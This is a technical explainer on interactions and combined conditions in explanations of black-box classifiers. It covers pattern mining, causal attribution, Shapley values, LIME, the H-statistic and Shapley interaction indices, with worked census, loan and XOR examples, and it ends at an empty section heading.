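# Combined causes and interactions in explanations of black-box classifiers, and how frequent-pattern mining finds them

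## Black-box classifiers and explanations made of several conditions

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, for example people into those who earn more than $50,000 a year and those who do not. It is a black box when its inner workings are unavailable, perhaps because its owner keeps them secret, or are too complex to understand. Explainable AI is the field that studies what the predictions of such models depend on. Its best-known methods give each input a score. Other methods return combinations of conditions, such as holding a degree and working in a profession, that affect a prediction only when they occur together, or affect it more strongly when they do. To find these combinations, researchers often use techniques from frequent-pattern mining, a branch of data analysis that searches tables for sets of values that appear together in many rows. They must then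 decide when a combination counts as a cause of the prediction in its own right and when it only combines the separate effects of its parts.

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, use the Adult data set, an extract of the 1994 United States census. They recoded it as 14 yes/no inputs (under 30, married, male, government employer and so on) for 48,842 people, 11,687 of whom earned over $50,000. The model they explain is a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, each of them a chain of questions that ends in a class. One tree is easy to follow, but it is hard to follow several hundred and work out how their votes add up.

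Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the usual approach as approximating the black box from its record of inputs and outputs. A method that needs only these inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, so it works on a forest of decision trees, a neural network or any other model that returns a class. Model-specific methods use something inside the model, such as the gradients of a neural network (how fast the output changes as each input changes), and work only on models that have it.

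One way to explain a model without examining its internals is to build a second model that copies it and is small enough to read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses this idea to define the problem formally. Given a black box and a data set, the task is to find a comprehensible predictor that can mimic the black box, then derive the explanation from that predictor. The copy's fidelity is how well it reproduces the black box's predictions. A copy with poor fidelity does not explain the black box, even if it is easy to read.

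Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set, and a local explanation describes one prediction. The two can disagree. Li and colleagues note that people under 30 mostly earn less over the whole census extract. But in their local ranking of inputs for one unmarried person whom the forest placed in the low-income class, *not* being under 30 contributed slightly towards low income. Being unmarried and having no degree contributed far more, and marriage and education also top their global list.

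### From records to conditions

A table of people mixes several sorts of column, and pattern mining needs them all in one form. That form is the item: one variable taking one value, or falling in one range. Categories convert directly, since "employer = government" is already an item. Numbers need cutting into ranges first, and text usually gets one yes/no column per word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. An invented census record would convert like this:

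| In the record | As items |
|---|---|
| Age 44 | under 30 = no, over 60 = no |
| Works for the state government | government = yes, private = no, self-employed = no |
| Bachelor's degree | degree = yes |
| Female | male = no |
| 38 hours a week | over 50 hours = no, under 30 hours = no |
| United States national | US = yes |

The cuts discard information. In the recoded census data, 30,721 people fall between the two age limits, and no item distinguishes a 35-year-old from a 55-year-old. An explanation built from these items therefore can't include that difference, even if the model uses exact ages.

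An itemset is a set of items that must all hold. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, also requires each item to come from a different column, and says that an itemset covers a record when the record satisfies every item. The itemset {male = no, self-employed = no, US = yes} covers the woman above, but would no longer cover her if she became self-employed.

A combined variable turns the itemset into a new yes/no column, with 1 where the chosen inputs take the chosen values and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues also require the 1s to be frequent enough to meet a threshold called minimum support. An analyst can then study a combination in the same way as a single input, including testing whether it affects the prediction while other inputs stay fixed. The cases with a 1 share all the chosen values, but those with a 0 are a mixture, which here includes men, self-employed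 women, and women from abroad.

Li and colleagues list this combination among the important variables for their forest. In the 1994 data, being male is by itself associated with a high salary. The combined variable identifies American women who work for a government or a private company, a group that is also likely to earn well.

A "no" value belongs in a combination only if it is informative. "Male = no" is as informative as "male = yes", so two yes-or-no inputs of this kind, such as sex and professional occupation, give four combinations worth considering. The absence of a word from a document carries very little information, and for text Li and colleagues combine only words that are present.

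### What "cause" can mean

Marriage goes with high income in the census extract. Three different questions hide behind that fact:

- What goes together in the data? Compare the married records with the unmarried ones and count the high incomes, or the high-income predictions, in each group.
- What changes the model's output? Take one record, switch "married" from no to yes, leave the other 13 inputs alone and run the forest again.
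- What causes the outcome in the world? Find out whether a wedding would raise this person's pay.

It is quite possible for marriage to go with high predictions, and to change the forest's output, without doing anything for anybody's salary.

Even the data and the model can part company. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model of two inputs that ignores one of them. In census terms, suppose the model predicts high income (output 1) for everyone with a degree and low income (output 0) for everyone else, and never looks at occupation. Suppose too that half the people in the data have degrees, and that exactly the same half work in professions. Learning that someone works in a profession raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because that person must have a degree. Writing "profession = yes" into the input, while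 drawing the degree from the data as before, leaves the expected output at 1/2:

E[output | profession = yes] = 1

E[output | do(profession = yes)] = 1/2

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to mark a value that somebody sets rather than observes. An attribution is a number given to each input for its share in a prediction, and it can be based on either set or observed values. If it is based on observed values, occupation is assigned a share in a prediction that it did not affect.

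This happens with real data too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input to the model, yet it received credit when they computed attributions from observed values. In a test on loan records, they moved each applicant's top-ranked inputs to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from set values than when it came from observed values.

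Chen and colleagues' other experiment shows that associations can be useful. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Rankings from observed values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had passed over. A biologist is interested in the model only as a way to learn about the genes, whereas a rejected applicant needs to know about the bank's model itself.

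An input can affect a model's output without affecting the real outcome. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, and stress that this implies nothing about causes outside the computer. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a linear model that fits its data well (R² = 0.943, where 1 is a perfect fit) and gives its five inputs weights of about the same size, although three of them do not cause the outcome. Pastor describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. Hospitals had been sending such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention, not the asthma, lowered their death rate.

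When do the two kinds of cause coincide? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, a later paper from Li's group, prove a result for yes/no inputs. Switching an input changes the model's output on average if and only if that input is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that:

- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly;
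- the independences in the data match those in the true causal structure;
- no variable in the system goes unobserved;
- no input is an effect of the outcome.

The census extract looks like a poor candidate because it has no column for talent or the state of the local economy. A good salary may also well make marriage more likely, in which case marriage is partly an effect of the outcome. Such inputs do occur in practice. *FADO* (2026) describes a case in which a standard attribution workflow, applied to data from a randomised marketing trial, highlighted a column that leaked the outcome.

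In work on explaining classifiers, "cause" mostly means an input whose setting changes the model's output. Li and colleagues use the word this way, and the outcome in their definitions is the forest's prediction, not the salary. It is easy to confuse causes of a prediction with causes of the real-world outcome, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage this confusion.

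### Causal graphs, parents and conditional independence

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. The parents of a variable are those with an arrow straight into it. Suppose that a degree makes professional work likelier, and that a model uses occupation but not education. The graph is

degree → profession → prediction

and profession is a parent of the prediction, while degree is not. Some invented figures for 200 people show how this appears in data. The model also uses other inputs, unrelated to these two, so it does not treat all professionals alike.

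| Predicted high income | With degree | Without degree |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 48 of 80 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Others | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Among all 200 people, those with a degree are twice as likely to get a high-income prediction. But the degree makes no difference among professionals or among the others. Degree and prediction are therefore conditionally independent given occupation, which means that if you already know a person's occupation, learning whether they have a degree gives you no further information about the prediction.

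The degree can still affect the prediction indirectly. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes the real-world variable from the model input that records it, and points out that the variable can affect a prediction through other variables it influences, even when the input has no effect. Overwriting the degree field would leave this model's prediction unchanged, but sending the person to university might change it by leading to a different job.

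The example follows from a general rule called the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its parents. A prediction has no effects among the inputs, so fixing its parents makes the other inputs irrelevant to it. Li and colleagues use this to search for the parents in a table of inputs and predictions, without needing the graph beforehand. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph. Without this assumption, an input could look irrelevant in the data and still have an arrow into the prediction.

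Arrows among the inputs are harder to recover than arrows from the inputs to the prediction, whose direction is known because the model computes the prediction from the inputs. A chain from education through occupation to working hours implies the same independences as the reversed chain, so independence tests cannot determine which way the arrows point.

So far each parent has been a single input, but a model's prediction may depend on a degree and a profession together and on neither alone. Pastor notes that a value may determine a prediction only in combination with others, so one then has to check how the prediction changes for whole sets of values. Trying every set is feasible only for small tables. For each yes/no input, an itemset can require yes, require no, or leave the input out, so the 14 inputs of the census extract allow 3^14 itemsets, nearly 4.8 million, and each further input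 triples the number.

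## What one score per variable leaves out

Searching millions of itemsets is worthwhile only if a list with one score per input misses something. Four very small models show what such a list can miss. Each is a function of two independent binary inputs, x1 and x2, that are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

AND returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. A bank's model works this way if it approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean credit record. OR returns 1 when at least one input is 1. XOR, short for "exclusive or", returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works this way. Flipping either switch changes the lamp, so the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether it is on. The fourth function, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·(1−x2), is additive, meaning that its output is the sum of a separate contribution from each input. You can read the output as a probability.

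| x1 | x2 | AND | OR | XOR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the additive function, switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 whatever the value of x2. In AND, the same switch adds 1 if x2 is 1 and nothing if x2 is 0. In OR, it adds 1 if x2 is 0 and nothing if x2 is 1. The inputs interact in AND and OR because the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

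XOR is the extreme case. Switching x1 on adds 1 when x2 is 0 and subtracts 1 when x2 is 1, so its average effect is zero. An analyst who compared records with x1 = 1 to those with x1 = 0 would find an average output of 1/2 in both groups and might drop x1 as irrelevant. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses an XOR of three inputs, where averaging over any one input leaves a constant, so even knowing the other two doesn't help predict the output.

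### How LIME and Shapley values produce a score

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by making many altered copies of the record, running the black box on each copy, and fitting a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The formula's coefficients are slopes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn each slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the record's value for that variable and the variable's average in the training data.

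Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known method that applies them to models. Write v(S) for the average output when the inputs in S keep the record's values and the other inputs take values from a background set of records. Then add the inputs one at a time, note how much v changes at each step, and average over every possible order. Two inputs have only two orders, so the score of x1 is

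φ1 = ½·[v(x1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(x1, x2) − v(x2)]

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that only this way of scoring has together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference.
- Missingness: an input that never changes v gets 0.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get the same score.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, each score is the sum of the scores for those functions.

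The scores also depend on the background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) works through the function x1·x2, which is AND for yes/no inputs, at the input (1,1). If the background is the single record (0,0), each input has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the record, gives the same answer from (0,0). But if the line starts from (1,0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1, because only x2 changes along the line. With all four input pairs as the background, both Shapley values are 0.375. All of these answers are correct, and they differ because they compare the prediction with different starting points.

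### Two functions with the same scores

XOR and the additive function both output 1 on the input (1,0). With a uniform background, where all four input pairs are equally common, the average output of both functions is 1/2. That leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two variables.

| | XOR | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v(x2) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 |
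| Score of x1 | ½·0 + ½·0.5 = 0.25 | ½·0.25 + ½·0.25 = 0.25 |
| Score of x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two explanations are identical, but the functions respond quite differently to changes:

| Change to the input (1,0) | XOR | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Flip x1 alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip x2 alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip both | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the output is the chance that a bank refuses a loan. Under XOR, changing one variable gets the applicant the loan, but changing both leads to another refusal. Under the additive function, the applicant has to change both to be sure of the loan. The applicant can't tell from the scores whether to change one variable or both.

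The first table shows why. Each input of the additive function raises the average output by 0.25 on its own, whereas in XOR neither input changes the average alone and the whole rise of 0.5 comes from the pair. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides the value of each interaction equally among its members, so each XOR input also receives 0.25. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) concludes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other, and scores groups of inputs instead.

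Any other method of dividing the credit would also give the two functions the same scores if it kept efficiency and symmetry, two of the four properties. Efficiency fixes the total at 0.5 for each function. The two inputs are interchangeable at this record in both functions, so symmetry requires their scores to be equal. Each input therefore gets 0.25 in both functions.

Explanations of several records do distinguish the two functions. At (0,1), for example, both inputs score +0.25 under XOR and −0.25 under the additive function. But a common way to summarise Shapley values over a data set is to average their absolute values, which gives 0.25 for each input in both functions, so the global ranking is as ambiguous as the single explanation.

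LIME does slightly better here, if somebody checks its fit. Suppose a copy's weight halves with every value that differs from the record. LIME's formula is then exact for the additive function. For XOR, it gives the two inputs equal credit, as before, and predicts 7/9 at the record, 4/9 after one flip and 1/9 after two, while the true outputs are 1, 0 and 1. A careful user would see from the poor fit, though not from the scores alone, that something is missing.

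*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete (the paper's term for efficiency) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For moderately rich classes of model, a condition neural networks easily meet, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result applies to describing a model's behaviour near one record, spotting inputs it should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model many times can then beat more complex attribution methods. In the loan example, three runs are enough, one for each single flip and one for the double flip.

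A theorem about what can happen doesn't show how often it happens. Models trained on real data may be closer to the additive function than to XOR, in which case a list of scores would lose little information.

### Interactions in models trained on real data

One sign of interactions is that explanation methods disagree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to interactions and correlated inputs, and shows how interactions cause them. A "pure" effect measures what an input does on its own, starting from the average prediction. A "full" effect measures how much the prediction changes when only that input returns to its background values. Each method's score is the input's separate effect plus some share of every interaction it belongs to. Pure effects include none of the interaction, full effects include all of it, and Shapley values divide it equally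 among the inputs involved, so each gets half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one.

For XOR at (1,0), the pure, Shapley and full effects of x1 are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. For the additive function, all three are 0.25. An analyst can therefore tell the two functions apart by computing the pure and full effects, even though the Shapley values match.

Herbinger and colleagues remove the disagreement between pure and full effects by dividing the data into regions. Their simplest example contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of x1 is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out. But the effect is 3·x1 in the region where x2 is 1 and −3·x1 where x2 is −1, and the pure and full effects agree within each region. Their method, GRANITE, looks for such splits by trying cuts at various points along each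 input and keeping the one that most reduces the disagreement. It then repeats this inside each part, like a decision tree.

One test used models that predict hourly rentals in the Capital Bikeshare system from ten inputs describing the time and the weather. These models predict a number instead of a class, but interactions work the same way. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single curve for the hour mixes two patterns. The working-day input contributed only through interactions. A score based on its effect on its own would rank it as useless, although a proper description of the models' predictions has to include it.

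| Levels of splitting | Disagreement left, gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Two | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Three | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The table compares full and pure effects on test data, averaged over five runs. Each region is an itemset, such as "working day = yes" together with an hour before some cut-off. A few well-chosen combinations therefore removed nearly all the disagreement. But the percentages are relative to each model's starting level, so they don't measure how large the interactions were compared with the predictions. They also come from a single data set that suits the method. Herbinger and colleagues note that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly and may need many regions when they change smoothly. Hour and temperature still interacted strongly inside the regions GRANITE found.

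Another way to measure how important interactions are is to build a model without them and see how much accuracy it loses. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, did this with neural additive models. The basic version has one small neural network per input and adds up their outputs, so it cannot represent interactions. The second-order version adds a network for every pair of inputs.

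| Data set | Test records | Single inputs only | With all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 4,128 | 86.19% | 88.86% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 1,056 | 66.48% | 67.42% |
| Heart Disease | 61 | 85.25% | 85.25% |

Pairs also improved accuracy on a fourth data set, Bike Sharing, which fits what GRANITE found there. A separate series of models on the same data allowed interactions only within small groups of inputs. Their accuracy rose from 91.63% with pairs to 91.80% with triples and 92.95% with groups of four.

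Some of these gains are more convincing than others. In California Housing, the pairs corrected about 110 of 4,128 predictions. In COMPAS they corrected only ten of 1,056, and a gain that small could be luck, since all the results come from a single split of the data into training and test records. The COMPAS model with only some of the pairs reached 67.99% accuracy, higher than the model with all of them. On Heart Disease, every version classified 52 of the 61 patients correctly, but a test on so few patients can't rule out a modest benefit.

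Interactions also make a model harder to explain. Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction, meaning that small changes to the other inputs cannot alter the class as long as those in the set keep their values. When each input contributes separately, the number of checks needed to find this set grows only in proportion to the model's size. They prove that if a model allows interactions, even among a small fixed number of inputs, the worst case needs exponentially many checks, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. For the bike model with sets of four, their method produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 1,096 of 3,450 records.

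### Evidence that additive explanations are often close

Selbæk and Hammer argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they average each input's scores over records with similar values of that input, which gives one curve per input. They then add up the curves to predict the model's output for records the explanation has never covered.

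Two of the four small functions illustrate what this test measures. For the additive function, the average score of x1 is +0.25 where x1 is 1 and −0.25 where it is 0. Together with the matching averages for x2, these values rebuild every output exactly. For XOR, the score of x1 in a record with x1 = 1 is +0.25 or −0.25 depending on x2, so the average is zero. The rebuilt model therefore returns 1/2 for every record and explains none of the variation in the output.

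A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when one input takes each of its possible values in turn. Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up these curves gives the best possible additive summary, and any variation it misses is due to interactions. That summary captures all the variation in the additive function, two thirds of it in AND and OR, and none in XOR. AND is therefore much less of a problem for single scores than XOR, even though AND requires two conditions to hold together. The guarantee fails when inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in real tabular data.

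Selbæk and Hammer ran the comparison with four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They used 13 real data sets, eight of them classification tasks, and randomly split each into training and test records 20 times. For classification they report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

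| Predictor of the real outcome | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model, one smooth curve per input | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP scores | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME scores | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer fitted the additive model directly to the outcomes, and it achieves about 96% of the black boxes' improvement over guessing. They attribute the remaining 0.017 to interactions. If they are right, interactions add only a little to accuracy on typical tables of this kind.

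There are two reasons not to take this as proof that single scores are enough. The first is that the result may not hold for the recoded census data that Li and colleagues use, which has only yes/no columns. Selbæk and Hammer chose tables with many continuous columns and excluded any with more than 60% yes/no columns, because their test cannot distinguish between curve-based explanations of such columns.

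The other reason is that AUC here measures how well a model predicts the real outcome, not how closely it matches the black box. Two models can predict the outcome about equally well while disagreeing on many individual cases. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the predictions rebuilt from SHAP scores with the black boxes' own, the average R² over all 13 data sets was 0.798, where 1 would be a perfect match, so about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' outputs was missing. Some of that loss comes from correlated inputs and from the averaging step, so it doesn't directly measure interactions, but it is much larger than the AUC figures would lead a reader to expect.

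Whether an explanation needs joint conditions therefore depends on the model and has to be tested. A description of the bike-rental models that treats the hour and the working day separately is inadequate, but there is no evidence so far that pairs of inputs add anything for the Heart Disease models. An analyst can test a model by rebuilding its predictions from the single scores and looking at the records where the rebuilt predictions fail to match the model's. Those records matter as well as the average, because if a model applies a special rule to 1% of applicants who meet three conditions, the rule will barely change its overall AUC but may decide the outcome for all of those applicants.

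## How an interaction is told apart from separate effects

When single scores fail to reproduce a model's predictions, an analyst still has to find out which inputs are responsible. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give a criterion for any particular pair. If the effect of one input does not depend on the value of the other, the function is a sum of two parts, each of which leaves out one of the two inputs. (Li and colleagues use the word in another sense, tied to their own measure of effect.)

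### The second difference

With yes/no inputs, checking for an interaction takes only a short calculation. Take the effect of switching on x1 when x2 is 1, which is f(1,1) − f(0,1), and subtract its effect when x2 is 0, which is f(1,0) − f(0,0). The result is the second difference:

Δ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

| Function | Calculation | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
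| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −2 |
| Additive | 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0.5 | 0 |

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that a positive interaction value means one input's presence increases the other's contribution, and a negative value means it decreases it. The inputs of AND reinforce each other, while those of OR can replace each other because either is enough. XOR goes further than OR, because switching on x2 reverses the effect of x1.

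The sign of an interaction depends on how the analyst codes the data. It reverses if the analyst swaps the 1s and 0s of one input, for example by renaming "clean credit record" as "bad credit record", or explains refusals instead of approvals. Under the bank's AND rule, it is correct to say both that a steady job and a clean record reinforce each other in producing an approval and that "no job" and "bad record" can substitute for each other in producing a refusal.

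A rule that mentions two inputs doesn't by itself show that they interact. Friedman and Popescu, whose models add up many weighted rules, each an itemset, warn that rules can cancel each other's interactions. Suppose one rule adds 0.2 for people with a degree and a profession, and another adds 0.2 for people with a degree and no profession. Together they add 0.2 for a degree, whether or not the person has a profession. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a rule with several inputs may only reflect the separate effects of correlated inputs. The second difference must therefore be calculated from the whole model.

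### Probabilities, logarithms and classes

Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 0.1 for people with neither of two risk factors, 0.2 for people with either one, and 0.4 for people with both. Whether the factors interact depends on the scale of the output:

| Output | Neither | Either one | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Logarithm of probability | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.92 | 0 |
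| Logarithm of odds | −2.20 | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| Class, if "default" starts at 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Class, if "default" starts at 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each factor doubles the risk, so the effects multiply, which means they add on a logarithmic scale. The last two rows matter most for classifiers. With the same probabilities, the factors combine like AND at one cut-off and like OR at another, and at a cut-off of 0.5 they have no effect on the class.

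The scale should depend on the question. A rejected applicant may care only about the class, while a lender estimating its losses needs the probability. But some interactions exist on every scale. If switching on x1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1, as in XOR, no order-preserving rescaling of the output can make the two effects equal.

### Three or more inputs

With a third input, the second difference for a pair may depend on that input's value. In a three-input AND, the second difference for x1 and x2 is 1 if x3 is 1, and 0 if x3 is 0. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a third difference of 1, which measures the interaction among all three inputs.

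The general version uses the same v(S) as the Shapley value, the output when only the inputs in S keep the record's values. The Möbius term of S, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For three inputs, the formula takes the value of the triple, subtracts those of the three pairs, adds those of the three single inputs, and subtracts the value with no inputs. What remains is the contribution that no smaller group accounts for. Adding up the terms of a set and all its subsets gives back v for that set, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) notes.

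The next table gives the terms at the record (1,1,1), against a background where every input is 0. The three-input XOR returns 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

| Function of three inputs | Each single input | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Because Shapley values split each term equally, every input scores 1/3 in all three functions, although their Möbius terms are quite different.

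The drawback is that a complete list of terms for one person would be too long to read. The 14 inputs of the census extract have 16,384 subsets, and each subset has its own term. Most measures of interaction shorten the list by averaging, and they disagree largely because they average over different things.

### Averaging over the data

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

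F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

To find the part that belongs to a set of inputs S, hold those inputs at their values, average the prediction over the other inputs, and subtract the parts of all smaller sets:

f_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)] − Σ f_T(x), summed over every smaller set T inside S

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. The constant for x1 AND x2 is its average output, 1/4. Setting x1 to 1 raises the average to 1/2, so the separate effect of x1 is 1/4, and the same holds for x2. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which leaves 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the interaction.

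*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that these parts are the Möbius terms of the averaged predictions. Their sizes still depend on the background. Against a background of (0,0), the interaction in AND at (1,1) is 1 and the separate effects are 0, because neither input changes the output alone. Against the data, each input has a separate effect because the other input is already 1 half the time.

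If the inputs are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the predictions. In AND, each separate effect and the interaction account for a third. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures a similar share for one pair, using partial dependence curves shifted to have a mean of zero:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

Both sums run over the records. Fⱼ and Fₖ are the curves for the single inputs, and Fⱼₖ is the surface for the pair. H² is 0 for the additive function, 1/3 for AND and OR, and 1 for XOR. Because the formula squares the differences, H² does not show whether the inputs reinforce or replace each other.

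It can also miss an interaction that changes direction. Take f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3, where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In every record, the effect of x1 depends on x2. But averaging over x3 cancels the last term, so H² for x1 and x2 is 0. Friedman and Popescu define two other versions that detect this interaction, one for an input with all the others and one for three inputs jointly. Both give 1/3 here.

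They tested the approach on 5,000 artificial records, each with 100 inputs, only eight of which mattered. Three of these formed a three-way interaction, two interacted as a pair, and three acted separately. The statistics recovered this structure. Allowing interactions also reduced the model's error in estimating the true function from 0.43 to 0.18.

To judge whether a value of H was large, Friedman and Popescu simulated what it would be without interactions. They fitted an additive model, generated new outcomes from it, retrained the full model on those outcomes and computed H again. They repeated this ten times to get a reference level. For a classifier, the new outcomes are classes drawn at random using the additive model's probabilities.

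The raw statistic is less reliable. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, applied it to a gradient boosting model trained on artificial data. The statistic missed the real pair, and the two pairs it ranked highest were made up of inputs that played no part in the true function. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that this can happen when a pair hardly affects the prediction, because both sums in the formula are then close to zero and their ratio is unstable. Friedman and Popescu suggest testing only inputs that matter overall, or dividing by the variation of the whole model to find the influential interactions.

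The problem appears to persist. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained models on artificial functions with known interacting pairs and checked how many of the top-ranked pairs were real. With the H-statistic, 100% of the top-ranked pairs were real for random forests, 54% for gradient boosting and 15% for neural networks. When interaction scores were computed for individual records and then averaged, the real pairs ranked first every time.

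### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index measures interaction within one prediction. It computes the second difference for a pair many times, with different sets of other inputs already at the record's values, and averages the results:

I(i,j) = Σ [ |T|! · (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

Here d is the number of inputs, T is a set that excludes i and j, and

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T)

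The weights for each size of T add up to the same total. With three inputs, the index is the average of two second differences, one with x3 at its background values and one with x3 at the record's value. For the function x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3, the index for x1 and x2 is 1/2 at (1,1,1), although H² for the pair is 0. At (1,1,−1) the index is −1/2, so averaging the signed values over the data would again hide the interaction.

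Other measures treat the third input differently. For x1 and x2 in the three-input AND at (1,1,1), with a background of zeros, they give four different answers:

| Measure | Value for the pair | How it treats x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | 0 | x3 stays at its background value |
| Full interaction | 1 | x3 stays at the record's value |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | Average of the two rows above |
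| Shapley–Taylor index | 1/3 | The triple's term is split among its three pairs |

There is no single standard for scoring interactions because, as Tsai and colleagues explain, the properties that identify the Shapley value uniquely for single inputs leave several possibilities for pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency. The single-input Shapley values already add up to the whole difference from the average prediction, so adding the pair values usually gives the wrong total. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the total right by dividing higher-order terms among the largest groups it reports. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours those groups too heavily. Their alternative, Faith-Shap, chooses the scores for single inputs and pairs whose sums best match v across all sets of inputs, and also keeps the total right.

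Fumagalli and colleagues show what pairwise scores add by using a language model that rates film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" lowered the score on its own, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive pairwise interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

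### Interaction and correlation

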